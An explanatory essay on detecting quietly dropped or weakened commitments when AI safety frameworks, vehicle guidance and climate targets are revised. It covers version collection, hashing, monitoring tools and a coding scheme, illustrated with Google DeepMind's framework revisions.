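# Tracking what gets quietly dropped when safety frameworks are revised

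## Voluntary safety documents and what it means to drop a promise quietly

Companies and government agencies often respond to a new risk by publishing a document about it well before any law covers it. A company states what it will do to keep its product safe or its emissions down, while an agency states what it expects of the firms it oversees. Courts enforce few of these statements, and the issuer can revise them at will. A revision may add, sharpen, or remove promises. The issuer usually publishes a short account of the changes, such as a changelog or a blog post, and many readers will rely on it because comparing two long policies sentence by sentence is slow. If the issuer removes a promise and leaves the removal out of this account, readers can still find it by comparing the public versions, but nothing in the public record alerts them to it.

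### Three kinds of document

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will judge whether an AI model is too dangerous to train or release, and what it will do then. The idea comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to state which capabilities they could handle safely with their current protections, and under what conditions they would stop until the protections improved. The AI developer Anthropic put the first such policy into effect on 19 September 2023. Eight months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set, according to the UK government's press release on the agreement,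 *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks, while METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without one, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Most AI risk management remains voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

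US guidance for automated vehicles goes back to May 2013, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety agency, issued a preliminary policy statement with recommendations to states on testing self-driving vehicles. The agency updated it in September 2016 with the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, which asked companies testing or selling such vehicles to describe, voluntarily, how they had dealt with a list of safety topics. A year later, under a new administration, the Department of Transportation replaced it with the shorter *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, and further documents followed from 2018. Promises in this field cover both what the government says companies should do and what it says it will do itself.

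In a corporate climate target, a company pledges to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by a certain share from a base year, such as 30% below the 2010 level by 2020. The practice spread as investors began to ask for figures. The nonprofit CDP, which began in 2000 as the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends companies a yearly questionnaire on their emissions and targets. Since 2015, the Science Based Targets initiative has assessed whether companies' submitted targets fit international climate goals. These targets have an end date, after which the company has either met or missed them, while most promises in a safety framework have no such date.

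### If-then commitments

AI safety frameworks rely heavily on promises of the form "if a model can do X, the developer will do Y." The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, gives an example. If a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. If the developer can't do this in time, it delays the release, or even further development, until it can.

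The capability threshold is the level of ability in the "if" half, and a model that reaches it requires stronger safeguards. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks contain such thresholds. Developers cannot check most of them directly. For example, nobody will give novices a model and a laboratory to see whether they can make a weapon. Developers instead use easier tests and treat a good score as an early warning. Some thresholds have already taken effect. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the level its framework labels Critical for cybersecurity, and that the model therefore required stronger safeguards.

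The Carnegie Endowment primer presents if-then commitments as a compromise. People who expect dangerous models soon can expect safeguards soon, and people who doubt that such models will ever arrive give up little beyond the effort of testing. This conditional structure also makes the promise fragile. It demands least of the issuer on the day of publication and most when a model nears the threshold, and the issuer can revise the text at any time in between. The issuer can raise the threshold, choose a milder safeguard, test less often, or change "will delay" to "may delay", and the text will still look like an if-then commitment.

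### What counts as dropping a promise

A company drops a promise when it removes or weakens the promise without having fulfilled it. Removal is the plainest case, where a sentence in one version has no counterpart in the next. Loosening keeps the sentence but makes it less binding, for instance by cutting out an outside evaluator or narrowing what the company will publish. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of AI safety frameworks and found loosening far more common than removal. Across eight revisions for which the developer had published some account, developers weakened 148 commitments and removed 31.

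Another eight commitments were relocated. A relocated commitment leaves the document but survives in a companion document, such as a separate compliance policy, or in a list of nonbinding recommendations. This can be harmless, but the new location may have looser rules for revision. Anthropic stated in 2023 that its board must approve any change to its Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long Term Benefit Trust, a company governance body. A promise moved to another document may no longer be subject to that check.

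A promise can also expire when its deadline passes and the issuer reports no outcome. Nobody has edited the text, so even a careful comparison of versions may show no change. Climate targets are especially prone to this because they have deadlines.

A promise may be missing from a revised document because the issuer fulfilled it rather than dropped it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains an example. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, one that would match the combined efforts of its outside bug bounty participants. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October, but kept the old wording and both dates in a public archive.

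### Quiet, secret and wrong

An issuer drops a promise quietly when its own account of the revision does not identify the drop. The account may be a changelog, a table of versions, an announcement, or a redline, which is a marked-up copy showing every textual difference between two versions. Press coverage and employees' personal posts do not count, because the issuer did not publish them. When a promise expires, the drop is quiet if the issuer never reported the outcome.

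Quiet differs from secret. Often both versions are on the web and anyone may compare them. The obstacle is labor: Zhu traced 73 separate commitments in the first version of Anthropic's policy alone, and a reader who wanted to know what became of each would have to find its counterpart in a successor with a different structure. Nor does quiet imply a motive. Developers leave some of their improvements out of their accounts as well, Zhu found, which is what one would expect if the people who write changelogs record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest. (Zhu also found that developers leave out weakenings more often, so oversight may not be the whole explanation.)

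Whether a change was wrong is a separate question, because some rules should be dropped. Anthropic called its first commitments a "current best guess" and expected that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly be necessary. Dropping a test that no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones improves the policy, even if the developer leaves the change out of the changelog.

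An announced change can be a large retreat. Meta's framework once ruled out the external release of any model at its "high" risk threshold. The 2026 version permits release if Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk. Meta disclosed this change, though readers may think it a bad decision. Its changelog, which Zhu reproduces, lists the change as one from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." METR's original proposal also allowed open retreats. Under that proposal, a developer that judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies might in some circumstances continue past its own limits, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe.

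The companies at Seoul agreed to be open about revisions, but only in loose terms. AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes a commitment to explain, through public updates, how and why their approaches evolve. A company could satisfy that wording with an essay on why its policy needed rethinking, without mentioning half the promises that changed. METR asked for more, saying that policy changes should not happen in a "rushed or opaque way", and its own web page shows that this can take little effort. When METR edited the page in October 2023, it added a dated notice and a link to the original version, and a footnote identifies one of the edited paragraphs and explains why it changed.

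### An invented example

Suppose an AI developer has a three-sentence safety policy and revises all three sentences after a year. Its changelog is one line: "We now allow release above the danger threshold with approved safeguards, and we have adjusted our testing schedule."

| Version 1 | Version 2 | What a reader learns from the changelog |
|---|---|---|
| If a model reaches the danger threshold, we will not release it. | If a model reaches the danger threshold, we will release it only with safeguards that our safety team approves. | The company now permits release. The change is **announced**. |
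| We will test our models every three months. | We will test our models every twelve months. | The schedule is different, in an unknown direction. The change is **partially announced**. |
| We will give outside experts access to each model before release. | We may give outside experts access to each model before release. | Nothing. The change is **silent**. |

The first change is the biggest retreat of the three, and the company has acknowledged it. The second is harder to classify. "Adjusted" could equally describe a move from yearly tests to quarterly ones, so only a reader who opens both versions will discover that testing now happens a quarter as often. The third depends on a single word. Someone who skims version 2 will find a sentence about outside experts where there was one before and may well assume that the promise stands. Adding a vague phrase such as "and other minor updates"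 to the changelog would not have helped, because it would not direct readers to any particular sentence.

Under version 2, the company's own team decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release, and outsiders who might have questioned that decision are no longer guaranteed access to the model. The changelog mentions the team's new discretion but not the loss of guaranteed access, so its readers can't tell that the team's decisions have also become harder to check.

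Real revisions are usually harder to classify. A single sentence may become stricter in one respect and looser in another, so coders need written rules to treat such cases consistently.

### The baseline problem

If the same company released a model without giving any outside expert access to it, an auditor using version 1 would find a broken promise. An auditor using version 2 would not, because a company that "may" grant access may also refuse it. As Zhu points out, whenever auditors read only the latest version, each silent change becomes part of the baseline against which they judge the company.

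The effect builds up over successive revisions. Suppose version 3 deletes the sentence on outside experts, and the changelog accurately describes this as removing an optional practice. Readers who compare only versions 2 and 3 will see a minor change. They would have to read version 1 as well to see that the company gave up a firm promise in two steps, first by making it optional without saying so and then by deleting it.

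Revisions also cause problems for researchers who grade safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice among its peers would score 51%, almost triple the median. Such grades are useful, but each applies to only one version of a framework, and frameworks change often. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, each with a redline. A grade for an old version may reflect promises that the developer no longer makes, and a grade for the new version doesn't by itself show which promises were dropped. Laws in the European Union and California now refer to these documents, so regulators can also end up starting from a weakened set of promises.

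For climate targets, the missing baseline is usually an old number. An investor who sees a 2035 target in a company's latest sustainability report may not be able to tell from that report whether the company met an earlier target for 2025, or ever had one.

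## Collecting every version

Finding what an issuer dropped requires the older texts, which issuers do not always keep online. Zhu collected 49 documents for *Silent Revision*, 14 of them from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that has saved copies of web pages since 1996. Those 14 include Meta's entire first framework.

Zhu's September 2026 corpus covers the twelve developers with a published framework. Its manifest has 52 rows, 43 for frameworks and 9 for companion documents. The framework rows consist of 31 labeled versions, nine files that developers replaced without changing the label, and three Korean-language texts from Naver. Anthropic published nine of the labeled versions, xAI five and Google DeepMind four, while five developers have published only one version each. Zhu found a text for every framework row, but three companion documents are missing from the corpus.

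### Listing the versions

A collector should list the versions before downloading them, because someone who saves whatever a search turns up will not know what is missing. Zhu checked each developer's framework page and version history first, then announcement posts, and then the Internet Archive's record of captures. Zhu left out the reports that developers publish about individual models, since those describe what a developer did at one moment, not standing policy.

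Anthropic makes the first step easy. Its policy page gives the effective date of each version and links to redlines, and Anthropic promises to log future changes both there and in the policy document. Such a list still goes out of date. On 26 May 2026 the page listed eight versions, ending with 3.3, while the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a ninth entry for 8 July. The page also records changes to companion documents, which are easy to miss. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two goals in its safety roadmap and was updating it. Zhu's manifest has roadmaps from February and July but none from April.

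Outside indexes help a collector find versions to check. METR has kept a public list of safety policies since February 2025, and its *Published company policies* lists all nine Anthropic versions by number, with a month for each except the newest. Zhu consulted such lists but never used one as the only evidence that a version existed. An index organized by version number can also miss a file that shares its number with another. METR lists Anthropic's version 2.0 once, although Anthropic published two different files under that number.

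Zhu also refused to infer a missing version from a gap in the numbering. Meta's earliest framework in the corpus is version 1.1, but version 1.0 may have been an internal draft or may never have existed. A collector who assumed otherwise would record version 1.0 as lost and might accuse Meta of hiding it.

Titles can also mislead. Meta called its first document the Frontier AI Framework and its second the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so a search for the old title could miss the successor. Microsoft and OpenAI each have a Frontier Governance Framework, but Microsoft's is its main safety policy, while OpenAI's is a companion to its main policy.

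### Storing the files, and what a hash proves

For each document, Zhu stored the file as published, a plain-text extraction, a note of where the file came from, and a cryptographic hash. The hash function Zhu used, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a 64-character string. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same string. If a reader downloads a framework and its hash matches the one in the manifest, the reader has exactly the file that Zhu analyzed.

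Evidence of who published a file, and when, has to come from the source record, and ideally also from a capture by an archive independent of both the issuer and the collector. A matching hash is not enough, because anyone could type up a document, call it version 1.3 and compute its hash. Publishing the hashes does restrain the collector. Zhu has deposited the corpus in a public repository, so any reader with the original manifest could detect whether Zhu had later altered a file.

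Two different hashes don't show that the wording changed, either, because a company may have only fixed a font or compressed an image. A collector has to compare the extracted texts, and extraction can introduce errors. In the text extracted from the first file of OpenAI's second framework, from April 2025, one claim appears twice because the PDF has a duplicate layer of text. When Google DeepMind corrected a link in its framework, the new link target did not appear in the extracted text. Collectors should therefore keep both the original file and the extracted text. Zhu also checked the stored texts against nine passages that Stelling and colleagues had quoted from the frameworks with page references, and all nine matched.

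The developer's own account of each revision belongs in the same folder, though it may be hard to find. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft put their changelogs in appendices, Google DeepMind has used both blog posts and a section of the framework, and Naver explained its revision partly in a press release. Zhu saved one account per pair of versions, with its source and retrieval date. For xAI, Zhu recorded that a search had found no account, so that later readers would know someone had looked.

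Companion documents belong in the collection too, since promises may have been moved into them. So do both texts of any document published in two languages. Naver's 2024 framework exists in English only as a summary page, and comparing that summary with the full 2026 document makes some old promises look new.

### Files replaced under the same label

An issuer can also change a document without creating a new version, by uploading a different file to the same address or under the same version number. Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" a month apart may have different texts. Zhu found nine re-uploads that kept the same label, from seven developers. The dates below come from Zhu's file labels.

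| Framework | Date of new file | What changed | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic 1.0 | 20 July 2024 | Newer baseline scores behind a testing trigger | No |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 1 November 2024 | Link to version 1.0 added | No |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 13 February 2025 | A contributor's surname corrected | No |
| Microsoft 1 | 26 February 2025 | Broken words repaired | No |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 28 March 2025 | Note about a corrected link added | No |
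| Meta 1.1 | 28 March 2025 | Scope of the framework and condition for withholding a model | **Yes** |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 2 April 2025 | A line removed from the table of contents | No |
| OpenAI 2 | 11 June 2025 | Punctuation and duplicated text | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | 22 August 2025 | "AISI" removed from a sentence | No |

Most of these are small repairs that any publisher makes, but Meta's is different. Its original scope statement covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the leading models, and Meta deleted the words "match or" and "most advanced". Read literally, the new wording means that a company that matched its rivals without surpassing them could keep releasing models outside its own framework. Meta also replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" in its condition for withholding a model. It made these edits without changing the version number from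 1.1.

Two days after publishing its framework, xAI edited the list of organizations it had worked with to identify topics for its biological-weapons filter. The new file left out "AISI", an abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute. Zhu does not count the edit as material, but it withdraws a factual claim about who took part, which would interest anyone checking how much outside help xAI had.

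Collectors can find such replacements by downloading every archived capture of an address and comparing their hashes. They can't rely on the developer to provide the older text. In eight of the nine cases, Zhu had to get the original file from the Internet Archive.

### When the issuer withdraws a version

The three documents that Zhu could not retrieve are early versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The current text, version 2 of 24 July 2026, has a changelog going back to 19 December 2025. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories in March 2026 and its thresholds for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons in June. Anthropic has removed the earlier versions from the portal that hosted them, so, as Zhu points out, readers cannot check the changes it lists.

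The gap also makes it harder to track changes to the main policy. Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped a set of commitments on security audits. Zhu found a looser counterpart in the compliance framework, so classed the commitments as relocated rather than removed. However, that counterpart comes from the framework's July version. The version in force in February is one of the missing three, so outsiders can't tell from the corpus whether the commitments moved to the framework immediately or were absent for some months.

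A collector can guard against this only by saving each document when it appears. Web archives are a poor fallback for restricted portals because their crawlers generally copy only what any visitor can open.

### The privacy-policy precedent

Zhu names *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020) as the closest model for the method. The researchers collected 1,071,488 English-language privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites, covering over two decades. They worked almost entirely from the Internet Archive and automated each step.

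The researchers began with every site that had ranked among the 100,000 most popular between 2009 and 2019, and kept those in English. For each half-year, they took the archived copy of each site's homepage closest to the midpoint, which gave them 5.2 million homepages. Their program searched each homepage for a link whose text suggested a privacy policy, then fetched the archived copy of the linked page from the same half-year. This produced 1.29 million documents. Some weren't privacy policies, so the researchers labeled a sample by hand and trained a classifier to filter them out. On a held-out test set, about 98% of the documents the classifier accepted were real policies, and it accepted 94% of the real policies.

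The program found no policy for about three-quarters of the homepages. To learn why, the researchers inspected 100 random examples of each of the most common types of failure. Usually the homepage had no policy link, and they attributed only about 2% of the missing policies to faults in their program. In 5% of cases the link existed but the archive had no copy of the policy from that half-year. The program found a policy for 37% of homepages from the thousand most popular sites, but for under 10% of those from sites outside the top million or without a recorded rank.

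Unfortunately, the archive's coverage also dipped in the first half of 2018, when websites were rewriting their policies for the EU's new data protection law. Amos and colleagues measured their largest spike in updates in the same period.

Their design suits questions about the whole web, such as whether policies are getting longer, but it would not work for safety frameworks. Anthropic put four versions of its policy into effect between February and May 2026, and one snapshot per half-year would have caught only one of them. The dataset also contains no revision accounts, so it can show that a company changed its policy but not whether the company said so. Zhu's corpus is much smaller and took far more manual work per document, but it includes those accounts.

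### Automated monitors

A monitor collects versions as they appear by revisiting a page and saving a new copy when the text changes. Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* explains how one free, open-source system does this. A volunteer writes a short file specifying a document's address and which part of the page contains its text. The software fetches the page several times a day, removes menus, advertisements and elements that change constantly, and compares what is left with the last version. It also keeps the raw page, so someone who later finds an error in the extraction settings can rerun the extraction on the old copies.

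Large projects now use this approach. The German research institute HIIG started the Platform Governance Archive in 2021 with the rules of four social media platforms. It grew to 79 policies from 18 platforms, checked daily. In March 2026 the Applied Social Media Lab (2026) at Harvard released Transparency Hub, a searchable collection of over 20,000 documents from more than 300 companies. It uses AI to check the quality of new captures. Both projects focus on consumer documents such as terms of service and privacy policies. The nonprofit Midas Project monitors AI companies' policies.

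Monitors work quickly and continuously, but they react to any change in the text. On 5 September 2026 the monitoring service ConductAtlas (2026) logged a change to the page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. It recorded a new hash, one added sentence and three modified ones. In fact, the word "Loading…" had disappeared and a message about unsupported video had appeared. ConductAtlas rated the change as low severity and correctly said that nothing substantive had changed. In its summary it also said that the video message had replaced a link to another article, but that article was still listed one line further down.

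A more serious problem with the same alert is that ConductAtlas compared the text of OpenAI's announcement page, which links to the framework. If OpenAI had replaced the linked file under the same address that day, the comparison would not have shown it, so a monitor for safety frameworks has to track the PDF itself.

Monitors can also miss text that loads through scripts. Open Terms Archive does not run a page's scripts by default because doing so is slow, so it captures that text only if a volunteer changes the setting. Monitors also start late and sometimes stop. ConductAtlas began following OpenAI in March 2026, almost a year after OpenAI published the second version of its framework. An Open Terms Archive collection covering 48 generative AI services ran twice a day from September 2023 but has an end date of 1 December 2025.

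For about a dozen developers, it makes sense to have a monitor flag possible changes and a person confirm each alert, save the files and look for the developer's account of what changed. Anything published before monitoring began still has to come from the developer or a web archive.

### Vehicle guidance and climate targets

The same search order works for US vehicle guidance, starting with the websites of the Department of Transportation and its car safety agency. The Federal Register, the government's daily journal, is a useful second source because its notices stay available after an agency reorganizes its site. The department has tended to give each revision a new title, so collectors are unlikely to confuse two versions but may not realize that one is a revision of the other.

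Climate targets rarely have version numbers. Companies state them in annual sustainability reports and in their answers to CDP's yearly questionnaire, so the closest equivalent to a version is one year's report. A collector needs every report from the year the company set the target until at least a year after the target's end date. Otherwise, the collector could conclude that the company never reported an outcome when it reported it late or in a different document.

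## Comparing two versions, commitment by commitment

A program can mark every word that differs between two versions. The output, called a diff, is complete but hard to use. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) refers to "relevant organisations" and promises that the framework "will be updated at least once a year." Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) spells "organizations" with a "z" and says the framework "will be reviewed at least once a year." A diff shows both edits as one-word substitutions, but the first changes only the spelling, while the second lets Google keep its promise by reviewing the framework once a year without changing it.

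Reordering also makes a diff harder to read. A diff program compares two texts in sequence, so it shows a moved paragraph as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google moved the danger of AI speeding up AI research from the misuse section to its own section, which makes many surviving sentences look deleted. Small revisions produce clutter too. The redline Zhu examined between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy had 15 marked passages. Six were editorial and the other nine added up to five material changes, but the markings alone didn't show which passages were which.

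### Listing and matching the commitments

Zhu therefore compares commitments instead of words. The coder first lists every commitment in the older version. A sentence qualifies if the company is its grammatical subject and the verb expresses a promise, an intention or a possibility. Conditional promises qualify, as do descriptions of practice such as "we conduct a risk assessment", because the present tense in a policy document usually describes a standing commitment. Definitions, descriptions of the risks, other parties' duties and reports of past tests do not qualify.

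Taken literally, this rule would exclude some of the most important text. The company is not the subject of "The safety case will be updated", and a capability threshold is a kind of definition. Zhu sensibly codes both as commitments, because the first describes the company's own work and the second determines when its safeguards start. But a second coder who had only the written rule might have skipped them.

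The coder then looks in the newer version for each commitment's counterpart, the passage that covers the same subject, even if its number, position and wording have all changed. To make this manageable, Zhu sorts commitments into nine categories. Six concern how the company will show whether a model is dangerous: what it tests for; when it tests and what result crosses the threshold; how it tests; whether outsiders take part; what it publishes; and what it must do after a bad result. The other three are governance, security and safeguards. Finally, the coder reads the newer version for commitments with no predecessor.

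Each commitment receives one of six outcomes:

- **Retained:** it survives without a material change.
- **Strengthened:** it now demands more, covers more, applies sooner, involves outsiders more or discloses more.
- **Weakened:** it has moved the other way on at least one of these points.
- **Removed:** it has no counterpart.
- **Relocated:** it survives only in a companion document or a list of recommendations.
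- **Added:** it appears only in the newer version.

Matching by subject lets the coder follow a promise through a complete rewrite, but the coder must judge how loose a counterpart may be. Zhu first coded an OpenAI promise of access for outside researchers as removed, then changed the code to weakened after three new rounds of coding all turned up a vaguer clause elsewhere in the document. The number of material changes also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. A sentence that promises three tests could count as one commitment or three, so totals from researchers who divide the text differently are not comparable.

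### Deciding whether a change is material

A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

1. the scope of the commitment;
2. the threshold or event that triggers it;
3. the people or bodies who must act;
4. how strongly it binds the company;
5. what the company will disclose, and to whom;
6. the consequence of a given result.

Zhu considered simpler tests. Counting every edit would have made material changes hard to find among the rewordings. Checking only verbs would have missed changes of scope, actor and consequence, which make up most of the material changes in the corpus.

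For the strength of a commitment, Zhu uses a ladder with four rungs, strongest first:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", or a plain statement of practice
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

Only a move from one rung to another is material. This makes coding faster and more consistent, but it hides some differences. A company that replaces "must" with "will" stays on the top rung. "Should", a common word in these documents, is not on the ladder. Qualifiers can also remove the force of a strong verb. In version 3.0, Google wrote that it conducts further analysis, including external evaluations, "as appropriate". The verb is on the top rung, but Google decides when the analysis is appropriate.

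Zhu applies a separate rule to lists. If a company promises tests "including" tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, Zhu treats the list as defining the promise's scope. The list may be incomplete, but the company is committed to each item it names, so dropping one is material. If the company promises tests and then gives some "for example", the items only illustrate the promise, and dropping one is not material by itself. This distinction is consistent with a standard convention for reading legal texts, but it is less secure here because nobody outside the company knows whether a lawyer or an engineer chose the word.

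When a commitment becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu codes it as weakened and flags it as mixed. Coders don't have to decide whether, say, a wider scope makes up for a weaker verb, but the rule biases the results toward weakening. Because the mixed cases are flagged, readers can measure that bias. Across the whole corpus, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments were weakenings, removals or relocations. Without the 54 mixed cases, the share is 70%.

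These rules don't measure how important a change is. Dropping a minor reporting duty and dropping a promise not to release a dangerous model each count as one material change. A count can show whether a revision weakened more commitments than it strengthened, but someone still has to read the changes to judge how much they matter.

### Google DeepMind, from version 2.0 to 3.0

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025 and replaced it on 22 September. Zhu traced 33 commitments from the older text and found 32 material changes. Google weakened, removed or relocated 17 commitments, strengthened 7 and added 8. Only nine or ten of the original 33 came through unchanged. (The paper's tables differ by one on the number of changes to existing commitments.)

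Zhu's codebook uses four of the losses as model examples. The older wording comes from an archived copy of Google DeepMind's version 2.0 (2025).

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI is speeding up AI research enough to be dangerous | Progress is "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
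| The safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are low enough, after release | "will be updated through red-teaming" (deliberate attacks on the safeguards) and new threat analysis | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
| Who reviews and approves | Governance bodies "such as" three named councils | "the appropriate governance function" |
| What the company watches after release | Misuse incidents, further test results, monitoring statistics and new threat analysis | "post-market monitoring" |

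The second row is the easiest to classify because the verb drops two rungs. In the same passage, Google added that material updates to a safety case go to a governance function for review, but the commitment still counts as weakened under the rule for mixed changes.

Three of the examples fit awkwardly with the rule about lists, because Google DeepMind introduced the doubling with "e.g.", the councils with "such as" and the sources of information with "like", which normally mark illustrations. The codes are still defensible because each passage also lost something firmer. The fixed base period of 2020 to 2024 disappeared along with the doubling. Version 2.0 called for periodic reviews of the safeguards, while version 3.0 sets no schedule for them. In version 2.0, the company also promised, with no "such as", that its AGI Safety Council would periodically review how the framework was working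 in practice. In version 3.0, Google instead promised a yearly assessment of its adherence, for review by "corporate governance bodies". That schedule is more specific, but outsiders are no longer told which body is responsible.

Version 3.0 also narrowed the research threshold. Version 2.0 applied it to any model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress by that much, while version 3.0 applies it only to a model that "has been used" to do so. A model that could have this effect but hasn't yet been used that way no longer qualifies. Both versions recommend stronger protection against theft once a model reaches the threshold, so the recommendation now takes effect later.

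Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a model assessed in October, lists as a finding that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." Under version 2.0, an outsider could have asked how close progress was to double the 2020 to 2024 rate. The current threshold has no multiple or base period, so a reader has to accept Google's view of what is substantial.

The cyberattack thresholds changed in a similar way. Version 2.0 had two, one for models that could drastically cut the cost of attacks on poorly defended organizations, for instance by fully automating them, and one for models that reduced the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more." In version 3.0, Google kept a single threshold, for help with high-impact attacks that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale." There may be good reasons for this, since a tenfold saving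 on a trivial attack is not a catastrophe and a measure of harm is closer to what the framework is meant to prevent. But testers can measure cost more easily than expected harm, and the threshold for attacks on poorly defended organizations has no clear successor.

The result can also depend heavily on how a coder matches passages. Version 2.0 said that if the available safeguards might not be enough, the company's response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until they were. Version 3.0 has no such sentence, so a strict coder would record a removal. A more generous coder would record the commitment as weakened, because external release of a model at a misuse threshold still has to wait for an approved safety case but the option of pausing development is gone. The loss is smaller than the subject suggests, since version 2.0 said only that the response "may" include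 a pause.

Google also allowed itself to consider what rivals' models can already do. It relabeled its whole approach to misalignment (the risk that a model works against human control) as "illustrative only".

The gains in version 3.0 were substantial too. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation, the ability to change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale in high-stakes settings. It also extended safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach a research threshold, which matters because a company could use such a model to build its successors without releasing it. Reviews for misuse had applied before "general availability" and now apply before external deployment more broadly. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the revision, featured manipulation and internal deployment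 prominently and described the threshold definitions as "sharpened".

### Version 3.1

By contrast, Zhu found that Google's next revision, on 17 April 2026, strengthened 10 of the 39 commitments traced, weakened 6, and added 11 new ones. Weakening made up the majority of changes to existing commitments in nine of the study's twelve revisions, but not in this one.

The main addition is a lower tier of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company can't rule out that they could undermine human control. A model that reaches the second now triggers periodic risk assessments. This is an improvement on Version 3.0, which treated the same ability as an illustration and set no criteria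 for acceptable risk.

Google also raised the level of theft protection it recommends for models at the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation thresholds. The new Security Level 2+ starts from the second level on a scale by the research organization RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. This is a strengthening, though a recommendation is the weakest kind of commitment on the ladder. Version 3.1 also lets Google decide that some other level of security is adequate.

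The revision also loosens some commitments. Besides changing "updated" to "reviewed", it adds a footnote that lets Google skip the full capability assessment before low-risk external deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk. The main text at that point became stricter, since it now states that the assessment comes before the first external deployment. The change is therefore mixed and counts as a weakening, though a reader who looked only at the main text would record a strengthening.

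The "updated" case is also not entirely clear. Version 3.0 promised a yearly update but then described a process after which Google "may" revise its thresholds and methods. Google could argue that it had always meant a yearly review and was correcting a wording mistake. That argument would not change the code, because the coding rules are based on what the text commits the company to, but it might change a reader's opinion of Google.

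A human reviewer who had no part in Zhu's study came to a similar view of the overall direction. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, calls the update a meaningful improvement and praises the new tier and the security standard. The reviewer found the new governance section thin because it does not identify who makes which decisions or who can block a release.

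That section was a natural place to restore the names of the councils, but Google didn't do so. It also didn't bring back the doubling, the base period or the promise that safety cases "will" be updated. A reader who compared only versions 3.0 and 3.1 would see no change in any of these, which is an example of the baseline problem.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list in late September. The October report on Gemini 4 Argon follows that version's scheme, assessing critical and tracked levels separately.

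### Grading each version instead

A researcher could skip the tracing, grade each version against a fixed list of good practices, and see whether the grade goes up or down. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, provide a detailed list for the purpose. Their 65 weighted criteria draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies risks, analyzes them, treats them and governs the whole process. For each of twelve companies and each criterion, 780 pairs in all, they give a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. (The study exists in two editions, with slightly different titles and figures.)

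Grading measures how good a framework is, which tracing cannot do. A company that promised almost nothing and never changed a word would have no dropped commitments under Zhu's method but would get a very low grade from Stelling and colleagues. Weighted criteria also let some changes count more than others. And because a grader reads each version separately, a complete rewrite doesn't create the problem of matching old commitments to new ones.

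Grading, however, has serious gaps as a way of finding dropped promises. One is that gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a company scores 50% on each of two equally weighted criteria, then loosens its rules on outside testing and improves its risk reporting, so that the scores become 25% and 75%. The average is still 50%, so a reader who follows the overall grade would see no change. This could easily happen in a revision like Google's move to version 3.0, which had 17 losses and 15 gains.

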